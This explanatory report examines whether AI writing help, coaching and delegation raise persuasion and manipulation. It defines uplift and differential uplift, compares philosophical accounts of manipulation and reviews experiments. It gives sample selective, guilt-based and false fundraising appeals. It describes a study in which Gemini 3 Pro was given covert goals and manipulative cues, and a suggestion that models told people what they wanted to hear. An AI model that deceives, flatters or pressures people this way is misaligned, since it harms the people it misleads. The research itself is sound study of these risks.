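# Does AI help with persuasion make people more persuasive, and better at manipulating others?

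## What is AI help with persuasion, and how is its effect measured?

AI help with persuasion means using artificial intelligence to prepare, practise or carry out an attempt to change someone's mind. The AI is nearly always a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text of its own, and most people reach it through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Before those chatbots came out, communication researchers already called part of this "AI-mediated communication". *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) describes it as communication between people in which a program modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them.

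In this report, a persuader is someone who wants to change another person's mind, and the target is that other person. Persuasion means changing the target's beliefs or choices by giving reasons the target can inspect and reject, while manipulation means bypassing or exploiting the target's judgement, often through deception. Testing whether AI makes persuaders more effective requires a different experiment from testing whether it helps manipulators at least as much as honest persuaders.

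### One tenant, three kinds of help

Take a tenant whose boiler has failed four times since November and who wants the landlord to replace it.

A tenant asking her landlord for a new boiler might use AI writing help. She types the dates of the breakdowns into a chatbot, changes a sentence in the letter it produces, and sends it under her own name. How much of the letter is hers can vary a great deal. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) varied this in their experiments for *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Their writers gave an AI model a rating of how far they agreed with a political proposition, a few bullet points, or a full paragraph to rewrite or improve. The writers then edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Similarly, the tenant could type only "ask my landlord for a new boiler" or give the chatbot a finished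 letter to polish.

With AI coaching, she asks the chatbot to play the landlord, tries out her arguments, learns which ones sound weak, and then closes the chatbot and phones the real landlord. Coaching can be far more elaborate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gave competitive debaters a tool that let them practise against an AI persuader, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted the target, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

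Delegation is the most extensive form of help, because the user sets the goal and the AI chooses all the words. The tenant connects an AI agent to her email, tells it that she wants a new boiler by the end of the month, and leaves it to write to the landlord and deal with his replies.

*Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) uses two dimensions from Hancock and colleagues that help distinguish these uses. Magnitude is how much the AI changes a message, and autonomy is how far it acts without the sender's supervision. Writing help can be high in magnitude, since the model may write the whole letter, but still low in autonomy, as long as the tenant reads the letter before it goes out. If she stops reading, she has moved most of the way to delegation, even though she is using the same software. Coaching fits the scheme badly because the AI doesn't write, edit or send any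 message. The tenant benefits only from what she remembers and can put into her own words.

People can also use each kind of help dishonestly. The same tenant could ask the AI for a letter about a sick child who does not exist, rehearse the story with the AI, or let the agent tell it.

### How a persuasion experiment works

If the landlord replaces the boiler, nobody can tell whether the letter persuaded him, because he might have done it anyway. Researchers address this problem by studying many targets and randomly assigning each one a message. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the message, so a later difference between them is due to either the message or chance. Statistics can estimate how large a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

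The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues follow what has become the usual pattern. Each target rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned the target to a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, after which the target rated the same stance again. A control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral, non-political topic instead.

Studies use a control group because ratings change even without persuasion. People answer a question differently the second time, or give the answer they think the researcher wants. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that average agreement rises from 50 to 57 in the persuasion group and from 50 to 51 in the control group. The effect is 7 − 1 = 6 percentage points, but without a control group the researcher would have reported 7. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*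 (2026) makes the general point that a measurement taken beforehand cannot replace a randomised control group, although people call both a "baseline".

Six points is the average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everybody could have moved by six points, or one target in ten could have moved by sixty and the rest not at all.

The measured effect is also an estimate, so papers report a confidence interval beside it. The procedure that produces a 95% confidence interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For two groups of *n* people each, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × *s* × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate, where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual changes vary. If *s* is 20 points and each group has 1,000 people, the interval around an estimate of 6 points runs from about 4.2 to 7.8. With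 100 people in each group, it runs from about 0.5 to 11.5, so the same estimate is compatible with almost no effect or a very large one.

Studies measure persuasion in different ways. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates direct outcomes (a changed belief, attitude or action) from proxies, such as how persuasive readers think a message is. Proxies are easier to collect, but a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Most experiments ask people for their views again within minutes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured effects both straight after the message and five weeks later. The later measurement is closer to what a campaigner would want to know.

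### AI against people, and people with AI

Many experiments on AI persuasion compare an AI with a human persuader. A win for the AI doesn't show that people with AI help are more persuasive than people without it, because nobody in these experiments had AI help. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people alone move targets by 5 points and an AI alone moves them by 9. A person with access to that AI might reach 9 by copying it, or 11 by adding something it lacks. The same person might also stay at 5, having ignored the advice or edited out whatever made it work.

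For this reason, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis of people working with AI on all sorts of tasks, uses two measures. Augmentation is the performance of the person and AI together minus that of the person alone. Synergy is the performance of the two together minus that of whichever is better alone. If the person and AI together reach 7 in the example, augmentation is 7 − 5 = 2 and synergy is 7 − 9 = −2. The person does better with the AI's help, but the pair still does worse than the AI alone.

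Studies that compare how persuasive AI and people are apply better to some kinds of AI help than to others. They show little about coaching, because the coached person must persuade alone. For writing help, they show what the AI could contribute but not how people would use it. For delegation, they come close to the right comparison, because the AI does the persuading in the person's place. Even then, the human persuaders in the study must resemble the people who would otherwise do the persuading. For example, a crowd worker arguing about a stranger's boiler is a poor substitute for a tenant whose own heating has failed.

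A direct test needs comparable persuaders with and without help. Researchers can randomise persuaders to the two conditions or have the same people work in both. Röttger and colleagues did the latter, collecting a paragraph each writer wrote alone and one written with AI help. In one of their experiments, readers rated their agreement before and after reading such paragraphs, with an off-topic text as the control. In such a design, the number of persuaders matters as well as the number of targets. If thirty tenants write letters and a thousand people read each one, the study still has a sample of only thirty persuaders.

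### Uplift and differential uplift

In this report, uplift is the result that people get with AI help minus the result that comparable people get without it, so it can be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main term, partly because it suggests that AI always improves results, and partly because organisations use it to mean different things, including any gain in human performance, help to people who want to do harm, and even the progress of one model over the last. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also calls the concept poorly defined, and argues that its meaning should follow from an explicit account of who might do what, with which resources.

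The measured effect depends on what people without the AI system can use instead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uplift studies as comparing people who have an AI system with a relevant baseline, such as people who have only the internet. A tenant without a chatbot can still find a template letter on a housing charity's website, so the chatbot's uplift may be smaller against that baseline. The effect of offering a chatbot also depends on how many people use it. If half of the tenants given access to a chatbot open it, and those tenants gain 4 points each, the average gain across the group is 2 points.

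Differential uplift is uplift for manipulative aims minus uplift for honest aims. To measure it, an experiment has to vary both whether the persuader has AI help and whether the aim is honest or manipulative, which gives four groups. The invented numbers below show each group's average effect on targets, in percentage points.

| Aim | Without AI help | With AI help | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 7 | 2 |
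| Manipulative | 4 | 8 | 4 |

Differential uplift is 4 − 2 = 2 points. In this example, manipulation starts out slightly weaker than honest persuasion and ends up slightly stronger, but differential uplift can be positive without manipulation overtaking honest persuasion. If manipulative attempts went from 1 to 5 and honest ones from 6 to 8, differential uplift would again be 2, and honest persuasion would still work better. A differential uplift of zero is not reassuring in itself, because manipulators may have gained a lot and honest persuaders the same amount.

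The choice of scale can even change which group AI appears to help more. For example, suppose AI raises the effect of manipulative attempts from 1 point to 2, and that of honest attempts from 6 to 8. Honest persuaders gain more points, but manipulators gain more proportionally, because their effect doubles while that of honest persuaders rises by a third. Both comparisons are correct, so anyone claiming that AI "helps manipulators more" needs to specify the scale.

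Published experiments mostly fill one or two of the four cells, partly because of the cost of recruiting enough targets. Differential uplift is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes the random error of all four groups. With the table's numbers, a standard deviation of 20 points, and 4,000 targets split evenly among the groups, the average uplift of 3 points has a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 4.2. The differential uplift of 2 points has an interval of about −0.5 to 4.5, which includes zero. Estimating it as precisely, relative to its size, as the average uplift would take nine times as many targets. A small study that finds "no difference" between honest and manipulative uses is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

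### Success, number of attempts and willingness

Everything so far concerns how well one attempt works. AI could also increase the amount of manipulation by making attempts easier, so that each manipulator tries more often, or by bringing in people who would otherwise not have tried. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) made similar distinctions for propaganda, where AI could make messages more convincing, make campaigns larger and cheaper, and lead more actors to find a campaign worth running.

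The report also gives a condition for when a model saves money. A campaign that uses AI must pay someone to read the drafts and throw out the bad ones. If the running cost of the model is negligible, AI is cheaper whenever

*L<sub>r</sub>* / *L<sub>h</sub>* > 1 / *p*,

where *L<sub>r</sub>* is the number of drafts a person can review in an hour, *L<sub>h</sub>* the number of messages a person can write in an hour, and *p* the share of drafts that are usable. Say a fraudster who advertises flats he does not own can write 10 messages an hour, or review 100 drafts of which half are usable. The ratio on the left is 10 and the one on the right is 2, so the model pays. An hour's work now yields 50 messages where it used to yield 10.

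The number of victims equals the number of fraudsters, times the number of messages each one sends, times the success rate per message. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Fraudsters | Messages each | Success per message | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 10 | 4% | 40 |
| Better messages | 100 | 10 | 8% | 80 |
| Cheaper messages | 100 | 50 | 4% | 200 |
| More fraudsters | 200 | 10 | 4% | 80 |
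| Cheaper messages and more fraudsters | 200 | 50 | 4% | 400 |

In the last row, the harm is ten times as large, although no message is more effective. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) therefore treats the speed and low cost of AI text as a mechanism of influence independent of how persuasive the text is.

The multiplication overstates the number of victims somewhat, because it assumes that the fiftieth message works as well as the first. Chen and colleagues point out that a target must receive a message before accepting it, and that most experiments skip the first step by showing the message to everyone. Outside the laboratory, spam filters block some messages and tired readers ignore others. If this cut success per message to 2%, the 100 fraudsters with 50 messages each would find 100 victims instead of 200, which is still two and a half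 times the original 40.

Making attempts easier also helps some persuaders more than others. The tenant has only one landlord and wouldn't help her case by sending him fifty letters, but the fraudster can write to flat-hunters across a whole city. So AI could favour manipulation through volume even if differential uplift per attempt were zero. The four-group experiment would miss this because the researchers assign the aim and fix the number of attempts. Evidence on volume has to come from counts of real messages and campaigns, and evidence on willingness has to come from experiments that let people choose whether to mislead.

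## How is persuasion told apart from manipulation?

To measure differential uplift, researchers have to sort attempts at influence into honest and manipulative ones, but they have no agreed rule for doing so. Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons, and from coercion, which uses force or threats, but they disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing the target's reason, as trickery or as pressure. Applying these definitions to the same messages gives different results.

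### One appeal in four versions

Suppose a volunteer for an eye charity wants her neighbour to donate. The charity pays for cataract operations, which cost £40 each and restore sight in nine patients out of ten. But only 40% of the money donated reaches the clinics, and the rest goes on salaries and fundraising, so funding one operation takes £100 in donations. The volunteer knows all this and could send any of these messages.

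| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Full facts | "Cataract surgery restores sight in nine patients out of ten. It takes £100 to fund one operation, because £60 of that goes on salaries and fundraising. Would you like to give?" |
| Selective | "Cataract surgery restores sight in nine patients out of ten, and it costs only £40. Would you like to give £40?" |
| Guilt | "It takes £100 to fund one operation, £60 of it for salaries and fundraising. You spent that on dinner on Saturday. Everyone else in the street has given, and I'd hate to tell them you said no." |
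| False | "Every penny you give goes to the surgeons, so your £40 will pay for a whole operation." |

Everything in the selective message is true, but the neighbour will probably conclude that £40 buys an operation. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) similarly treats it as manipulation when charity scams collect for a good cause without mentioning their overheads. The guilt message, by contrast, is open about the money.

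### Bypassing reason

On one view, manipulation influences people without engaging their reasoning. The standard example is a subliminal "Drink Coke" message that makes people buy Coke. Such messages probably don't work, but if they did, most people would call them manipulative.

Everyday manipulation, however, rarely stops people from deliberating altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten manipulative tactics, including guilt, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt their own judgement, and the target can still deliberate to some degree under all of them. The neighbour likewise reads each of the four fundraising messages, thinks about it and decides.

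Defenders can loosen the definition so that it covers any non-rational influence on a decision. The guilt message would then count as manipulation, but so would graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking. Dressing up for a job interview would count too, because it tells the employer little about what the applicant is like on an ordinary day. A better reply draws on the philosopher Massimo Renzo, who argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly. This account fits the selective and false messages well, because the neighbour reasons sensibly from what she has read and still gets the price wrong.

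Appeals to guilt are harder to classify. If guilt leads the neighbour to give £100 to a cause that morally deserves it, the message may have moved her towards the reasons she has or away from them, depending on whether we count moral reasons or her own interests.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. The false and selective messages both fit this definition. The neighbour knows that the volunteer wants a donation, but she doesn't know that an invented or missing fact is influencing her decision.

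The guilt message is a counterexample, because the neighbour can see exactly what the volunteer is doing. Parents can also see exactly what their teenager is doing when the teenager nags them for a new phone. Yet guilt trips and nagging are among the first examples of manipulation that people mention.

Defenders reply that the neighbour either can't resist the pressure, in which case the volunteer has coerced her, or can resist it and gives anyway, in which case she has acted on a poor reason that she had every chance to weigh. This is consistent, but it means that guilt trips, sulking and peer pressure never count as manipulation. A study that adopted this view would not count it as manipulation if an AI learnt to make people feel guilty.

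Another answer is that open influence can still be manipulation if the manipulator hides her intention. This fits Iago, who ruins Othello while posing as his friend, but not the teenager, whose parents know she wants a phone.

### Trickery

Noggle starts from the idea that a manipulator adjusts a person's "psychological levers", which are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. On this account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

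This covers much more than lying. In one of his examples, Jill is worried about losing her job, and her partner Jack reminds her of it while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. He says nothing false, but he hopes her anxiety will make her give in.

These ideals are the persuader's own. Noggle models this on lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, even if that belief is false. The same words can therefore be manipulation from one person and honest persuasion from another. Describing starving children vividly isn't manipulation if the speaker is trying to get the listener to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. Similarly, the volunteer's guilt message is a moral appeal if she sincerely thinks her neighbour ought to feel ashamed about the dinner, but it is manipulation if she thinks the shame is out of all proportion and uses it because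 it works.

One objection is that, on this account, a racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone if he believes the fear is justified. Noggle accepts this implication. He compares the sincere racist to someone who preaches that the earth is flat, who is wrong but isn't lying, and adds that sincere racism may be worse than manipulation.

A harder objection is that some manipulation seems to involve no trick. A person who gives in to nagging may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions, and may just want it to stop. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement. He counts this as a kind of mistake too, so he concludes that all manipulation consists in inducing mistakes. That seems right for someone who gives in and regrets it, but less convincing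 for a neighbour who sensibly decides that staying on good terms with the other people on the street is worth £100.

### Pressure

Other philosophers start from cases that are hard to explain as trickery. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible. On this account, manipulation lies between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than anyone could reasonably be expected to resist.

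The guilt message is then the only manipulative one of the four. Iago is the obvious counterexample, since he can manipulate Othello by deceiving him, without putting any pressure on him. Most writers in this group reply that pressure is only one form of manipulation and that they never meant to cover every case. Joel Rudinow had already combined the two ideas in 1978, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. Such a definition covers more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different things should both count as manipulation.

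There may be no sharp line between persuasion and manipulation. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. In his view, an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clear cases, for instance in exploiting psychological weaknesses or lacking transparency. If he is right, researchers who need a yes-or-no label have to decide for themselves where to draw the line.

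The table shows which messages count as manipulative under each account, assuming the volunteer considers the overheads relevant to her neighbour's decision.

| Account | Full facts | Selective | Guilt | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | Yes | Only if the volunteer thinks the guilt is excessive | Yes |
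| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No |
| Trickery or pressure | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The working definition, influence that bypasses or exploits the target's judgement, comes closest to the last row.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

These accounts all concern how the influence works, rather than what it does to the target afterwards. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate the two in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat rational persuasion and manipulation as kinds of persuasion. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the target's decision-making. That damage is a process harm, even if the decision turns out well. Outcome harms are the consequences, such as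 lost money or an injury.

Persuasion can involve a harmful process without a harmful outcome, or the reverse. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone gives good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal, but the person who follows the advice has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. The outcome is terrible even though nothing was wrong with the persuasion. In an opposite case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. The outcome is good, but it still seems that Irving should have used an honest method if he had one. Cases like this are why few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target.

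Real conversations often mix persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

A rival approach defines manipulation by whom it benefits and whom it harms. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* (Garassino, Masia and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from Anne Reboul's work on the evolution of communication. Persuasion is cooperative if it benefits the speaker and either benefits the hearer or does them no harm. It is exploitative, and therefore manipulation, if it benefits only the speaker and harms the hearer.

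On this approach, the wording of the four messages doesn't show which are manipulative. The neighbour loses money whichever one she answers, and whether she also gains depends on how much she values helping a stranger to see. If she would have been happy to give £40 anyway, even the false message might count as cooperative. This odd result arises for any well-meant lie. A defender could say that the approach answers the different question of why people keep listening to each other when speakers have their own interests.

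Harms and benefits are also hard to observe. Garassino and colleagues instead counted doubtful claims that a sentence takes for granted (presuppositions). For example, "We'll demolish the Euromonster", from a speech by Giorgia Meloni, takes for granted that there is a Euromonster. The researchers found more such presuppositions in ChatGPT 3.5's imitations of speeches by four French and Italian politicians than in the speeches themselves. The comparison doesn't show whether any listener would have been worse off.

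### Intention when an AI chooses the words

Now suppose the volunteer has never heard about the overheads, asks a chatbot for a short appeal and sends the selective message it writes. Her neighbour still draws the same wrong conclusion, but on Noggle's 1996 account she hasn't manipulated anyone, because she wasn't trying to lead her neighbour astray.

Other philosophers require less of the manipulator. Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate just by aiming to get their way while being reckless about the means. Michael Klenk thinks manipulators are people who don't care whether their method shows the target any real reasons. On either view, a volunteer who never checks the chatbot's draft could be manipulating her neighbour without wanting to mislead her.

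When people delegate persuasion to an AI, the AI does the influencing, and it is unclear whether an AI has intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several options: dropping the requirement that manipulation be intentional, keeping it and denying that machines manipulate, saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or blaming designers who took too little care. For studying effects on targets, dropping the requirement seems most practical, since the neighbour's mistake about the £40 is the same whoever wrote the message. But the persuader's intention still matters for differential uplift, which compares honest with manipulative aims. Even when an experiment assigns people an honest aim, some may send manipulative messages because a chatbot wrote them that way.

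### What researchers measure instead

Experimenters can't observe what a persuader is thinking, so they use substitutes that they can observe. The simplest is whether the message is false. A fact-checker doesn't need to know anything about the volunteer to establish that the charity does not pass every penny to the surgeons. But under this test, neither the selective message nor the guilt message counts as manipulation, while an honest mistake does.

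Some studies count manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did so in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. People discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or read information cards. The researchers measured process harm by how often the model used such cues. They also measured changes in what participants believed and did, as a stand-in for outcome harm. They called this second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments could have caused some of the change.

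Counting cues conflicts with Noggle's account, because he argues that no list of inherently manipulative techniques can work. A vivid description of famine might be a sincere appeal or a cynical one, and a rater who sees only the text can't tell which. Cue counts also depend on what is on the list, so the selective message might well score zero.

A hidden incentive is another possible sign. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, the model always had a covert goal. Some versions had instructions to use particular manipulative cues, while others had only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. Both would be manipulative under a test based on hidden incentives. Even the full-facts message could be, if the volunteer secretly earned a commission on each gift. The comparison group received information cards that were also one-sided, because the researchers chose them to favour one option.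 The cards were therefore something like the selective message, which is manipulation on the trickery account.

Harm to the target's interests is the test closest to the law. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Experimenters can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues settled for smaller changes in belief and behaviour. The test is also hard to apply to politics, where people disagree about which policies are in a voter's interest.

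### Fair deliberation as a yardstick

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way around that disagreement, using deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then state their views again. If people agree that this is a fair way to change minds, they don't have to agree on the right answer. Researchers can then check whether an AI moves opinion in the same direction as the polls.

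The team took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including voting reform, energy, taxes and AI chatbots. They recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Three-quarters of them discussed one of the topics with one of six AI models from 2025, and the rest chatted with a model about travel. The researchers then compared the average change on each proposal with the change in the original poll.

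The two sets of changes were positively associated. Chance alone would produce an association this strong in about two of every hundred studies for the political questions, and in about one of every hundred for the questions about chatbots. There was no clear association among the people who had talked about travel. So the models, acting as discussion partners, tended to move opinion in the same direction as deliberation had.

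The AI conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together as deliberation had. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. After the AI conversations, it hardly changed (+0.03). Individual opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

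The method is clearly incomplete as a test for manipulation because it looks only at where opinion ends up. A lie that happened to push people towards the informed view would pass, and an honest argument based on evidence that came out after the poll might fail. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar shifts can have different causes, and that a model could sometimes improve on the poll. Their study also had no human persuaders, so it didn't directly measure uplift. Researchers could measure uplift by having people write about the same proposals with and without AI help, and comparing whose readers moved closer to the poll's result.

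### How the definition changes the answer

Suppose an experiment measured AI uplift for each of the four fundraising messages, using readers' willingness to donate on a scale from 0 to 100, and found an uplift of 3 points for the message with full facts, 6 for the selective one, 0 for the one that uses guilt and 3 for the false one. With equal numbers of each message, differential uplift would depend on which ones the researchers label manipulative.

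| What counts as manipulative | Average uplift, manipulative messages | Average uplift, other messages | Differential uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Hidden influence | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Trickery or pressure | 3 | 3 | 0 |

From the same data, one team could report that AI favours honest persuaders, another that it favours manipulators, and two more that it favours neither. The two zeros mean different things, because the selective message counts as honest in the first row and manipulative in the last. Under a rule that required significant harm, a £40 donation would probably not qualify, leaving no manipulative messages to compare.

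The definition also affects how researchers describe a single honest user. Without AI, the volunteer might write the message with all the facts. If a chatbot shortens it and cuts the sentence about overheads, her appeal may raise more money. A researcher who checks only for false claims would conclude that AI made her more persuasive, while one who looks for hidden influence might conclude that it turned an honest appeal into a manipulative one.

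## Does AI writing help make a person's arguments more persuasive?

AI writing help has made people's arguments slightly more persuasive in some experiments and made no clear difference in others. Röttger and colleagues made the most direct comparison by having the same people write with and without AI. Other researchers have studied CVs, complaints to financial companies, policy messages and charity adverts, but not all compared similar people with and without help.

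### The same writers with and without AI

In the main study, which Röttger and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on three political propositions each, such as whether Britain should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then used either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph to produce a new paragraph for the writer to edit.

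Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they said they would rather use the AI's paragraph than their own to explain their opinion to someone. They weren't just saving effort, because they had already written their own. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI's paragraph, they said it reflected their opinion better than theirs did.

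A separate group of 10,017 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main analysis left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, since those writers would probably not have sent the AI's. On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the writers as more confident (+7.8) and more extreme in their views (+4.5) when AI had helped them. They also found the AI-assisted paragraphs clearer (+9.5) and much more informative (+23.4), and thought the writers were better educated and slightly less angry.

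Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, because the writer was the same person with the same opinion each time. Readers' impressions also matched the writers' self-descriptions less well when AI had helped. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but they approved paragraphs that made them seem so, even in a follow-up study where writers were warned about this effect.

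The distortion was smaller when writers gave the AI more of their own text. Across 20 rating scales, readers' impressions changed by an average of about 10 points when the AI had only a rating or bullet points, 6.0 points when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 points when it rewrote one. So a tenant who asks a chatbot to polish a finished letter to her landlord should come across more like herself than one who gives it only a few notes.

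### Effects on persuasion and trust

A writer can seem more confident without changing anyone's mind, so Röttger and colleagues tested persuasion separately in June 2026. They took 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main study. Each pair contained a writer's own paragraph on a proposition and an AI paragraph, including any edits, based on the same writer's bullet points. Each of 7,996 new readers read four paragraphs on different propositions and one text on an unrelated topic, such as lighthouses. They rated their agreement with the relevant proposition before and after each text.

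In another experiment, 802 readers played a game that measured how much they trusted the writers. In each round, readers received 20p and decided how much, if any, to give to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it.

The 400 pairs were the 200 in which AI had changed readers' impressions the least and the 200 in which it had changed them the most. The table shows how much better the AI-assisted paragraphs did than the unaided ones.

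| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra persuasion, in percentage points | Extra money given to the writer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 | 1.56p |
| Least distortion | No significant difference | 0.58p |
| Most distortion | 2.87 | 2.49p |

The same people wrote both sets of paragraphs, so the extra trust can't be due to the AI users being more trustworthy. But the game doesn't show whether readers were wrong to trust them, because the researchers fixed the returns in advance and no writer decided how much to give back.

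The 1.41 points measure uplift, because they compare the same persuaders with and without help. But they aren't a good estimate of the average uplift from AI writing help. The comparison included only pairs from the two extremes, and only paragraphs based on bullet points, which distorted impressions more than paragraphs based on full drafts. Someone who uses AI only to polish a letter may therefore gain less.

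The writers were asked to explain an opinion, so someone who asks a chatbot for the most convincing case possible, such as a campaigner, might benefit more. The estimate may also be less certain than it looks, because the statistical model accounted for differences between readers and between propositions, but not between the 400 writers.

### Distortion or weak first drafts?

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the gains in trust and persuasion come specifically from AI that distorts, not from AI help in general. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that AI help persuades, because they sorted existing pairs by the amount of distortion. To test whether distortion caused the gains, they would have had to assign it at random.

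The pairs with the most distortion probably differed in another way too, because AI changed readers' impressions more when the writer's own text was weak. AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs made them seem less confident than 90% of the others, but by only 2.6 points for writers who already seemed more confident than 90% of the others.

This could produce the observed pattern even if distortion had no persuasive effect of its own. Suppose a chatbot's paragraphs always move readers by 5 points, while Aisha's own paragraph moves them by 1 point and Ben's by 5. Readers will notice a large difference between Aisha's own version and the AI version, and hardly any between Ben's two versions. AI also adds 4 points for Aisha and nothing for Ben. Aisha therefore has both more distortion and a larger gain, but she gains more only because her own paragraph was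 less persuasive.

Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by comparing paragraphs across pairs. If AI mainly helps by improving weak drafts, the unaided paragraphs should be less persuasive in high-distortion pairs than in low-distortion pairs, while the AI paragraphs should be about equally persuasive in both. If distortion itself makes writing more persuasive, the AI paragraphs should be more persuasive in high-distortion pairs than in low-distortion pairs.

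The explanations also overlap, because the measure of distortion includes changes that most people would consider improvements. It averages the size of the changes on all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness. An AI that makes a muddled argument clear therefore counts as highly distorting, even though it helps readers follow the writer's reasons. Making a hesitant writer sound certain also counts as distortion, but that change could mislead readers about how much to rely on the writer.

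This matters for whether AI helps people persuade or manipulate. An experiment could separate the effects by randomly assigning readers to versions of an argument that give the same reasons but sound more or less confident. Röttger and colleagues developed a way of selecting less distorting drafts, but didn't use those drafts in the persuasion experiment.

### An earlier experiment with CVs

A large experiment from before ChatGPT gives some evidence on whether weak writers benefit most. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) tested a program that underlined mistakes and suggested changes to spelling, grammar and style, but didn't draft any text. In the summer of 2021, the researchers randomly offered it to half of the 480,948 people who were joining an online job market and writing the profiles that serve as their CVs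 there.

The main analysis covered the 194,700 people who wrote something in their profiles and had them approved by the site. Of those without the program, 3.09% found work in their first month. The rate was 0.25 percentage points higher for those with it, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). People with the program didn't apply for more jobs or ask for different wages, so better CVs seem the most likely explanation. Oddly, they didn't get more interviews. Van Inwegen and colleagues point out that employers rarely come across newcomers in searches, but that explains a lack of invitations better than a lack of interviews.

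The program improved spelling only among the worse half of spellers. Spelling also improved more among people from outside the main English-speaking countries, but their chance of finding work rose by about 0.22 points, compared with 0.38 for people from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The difference between these gains could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether weak writers benefit most.

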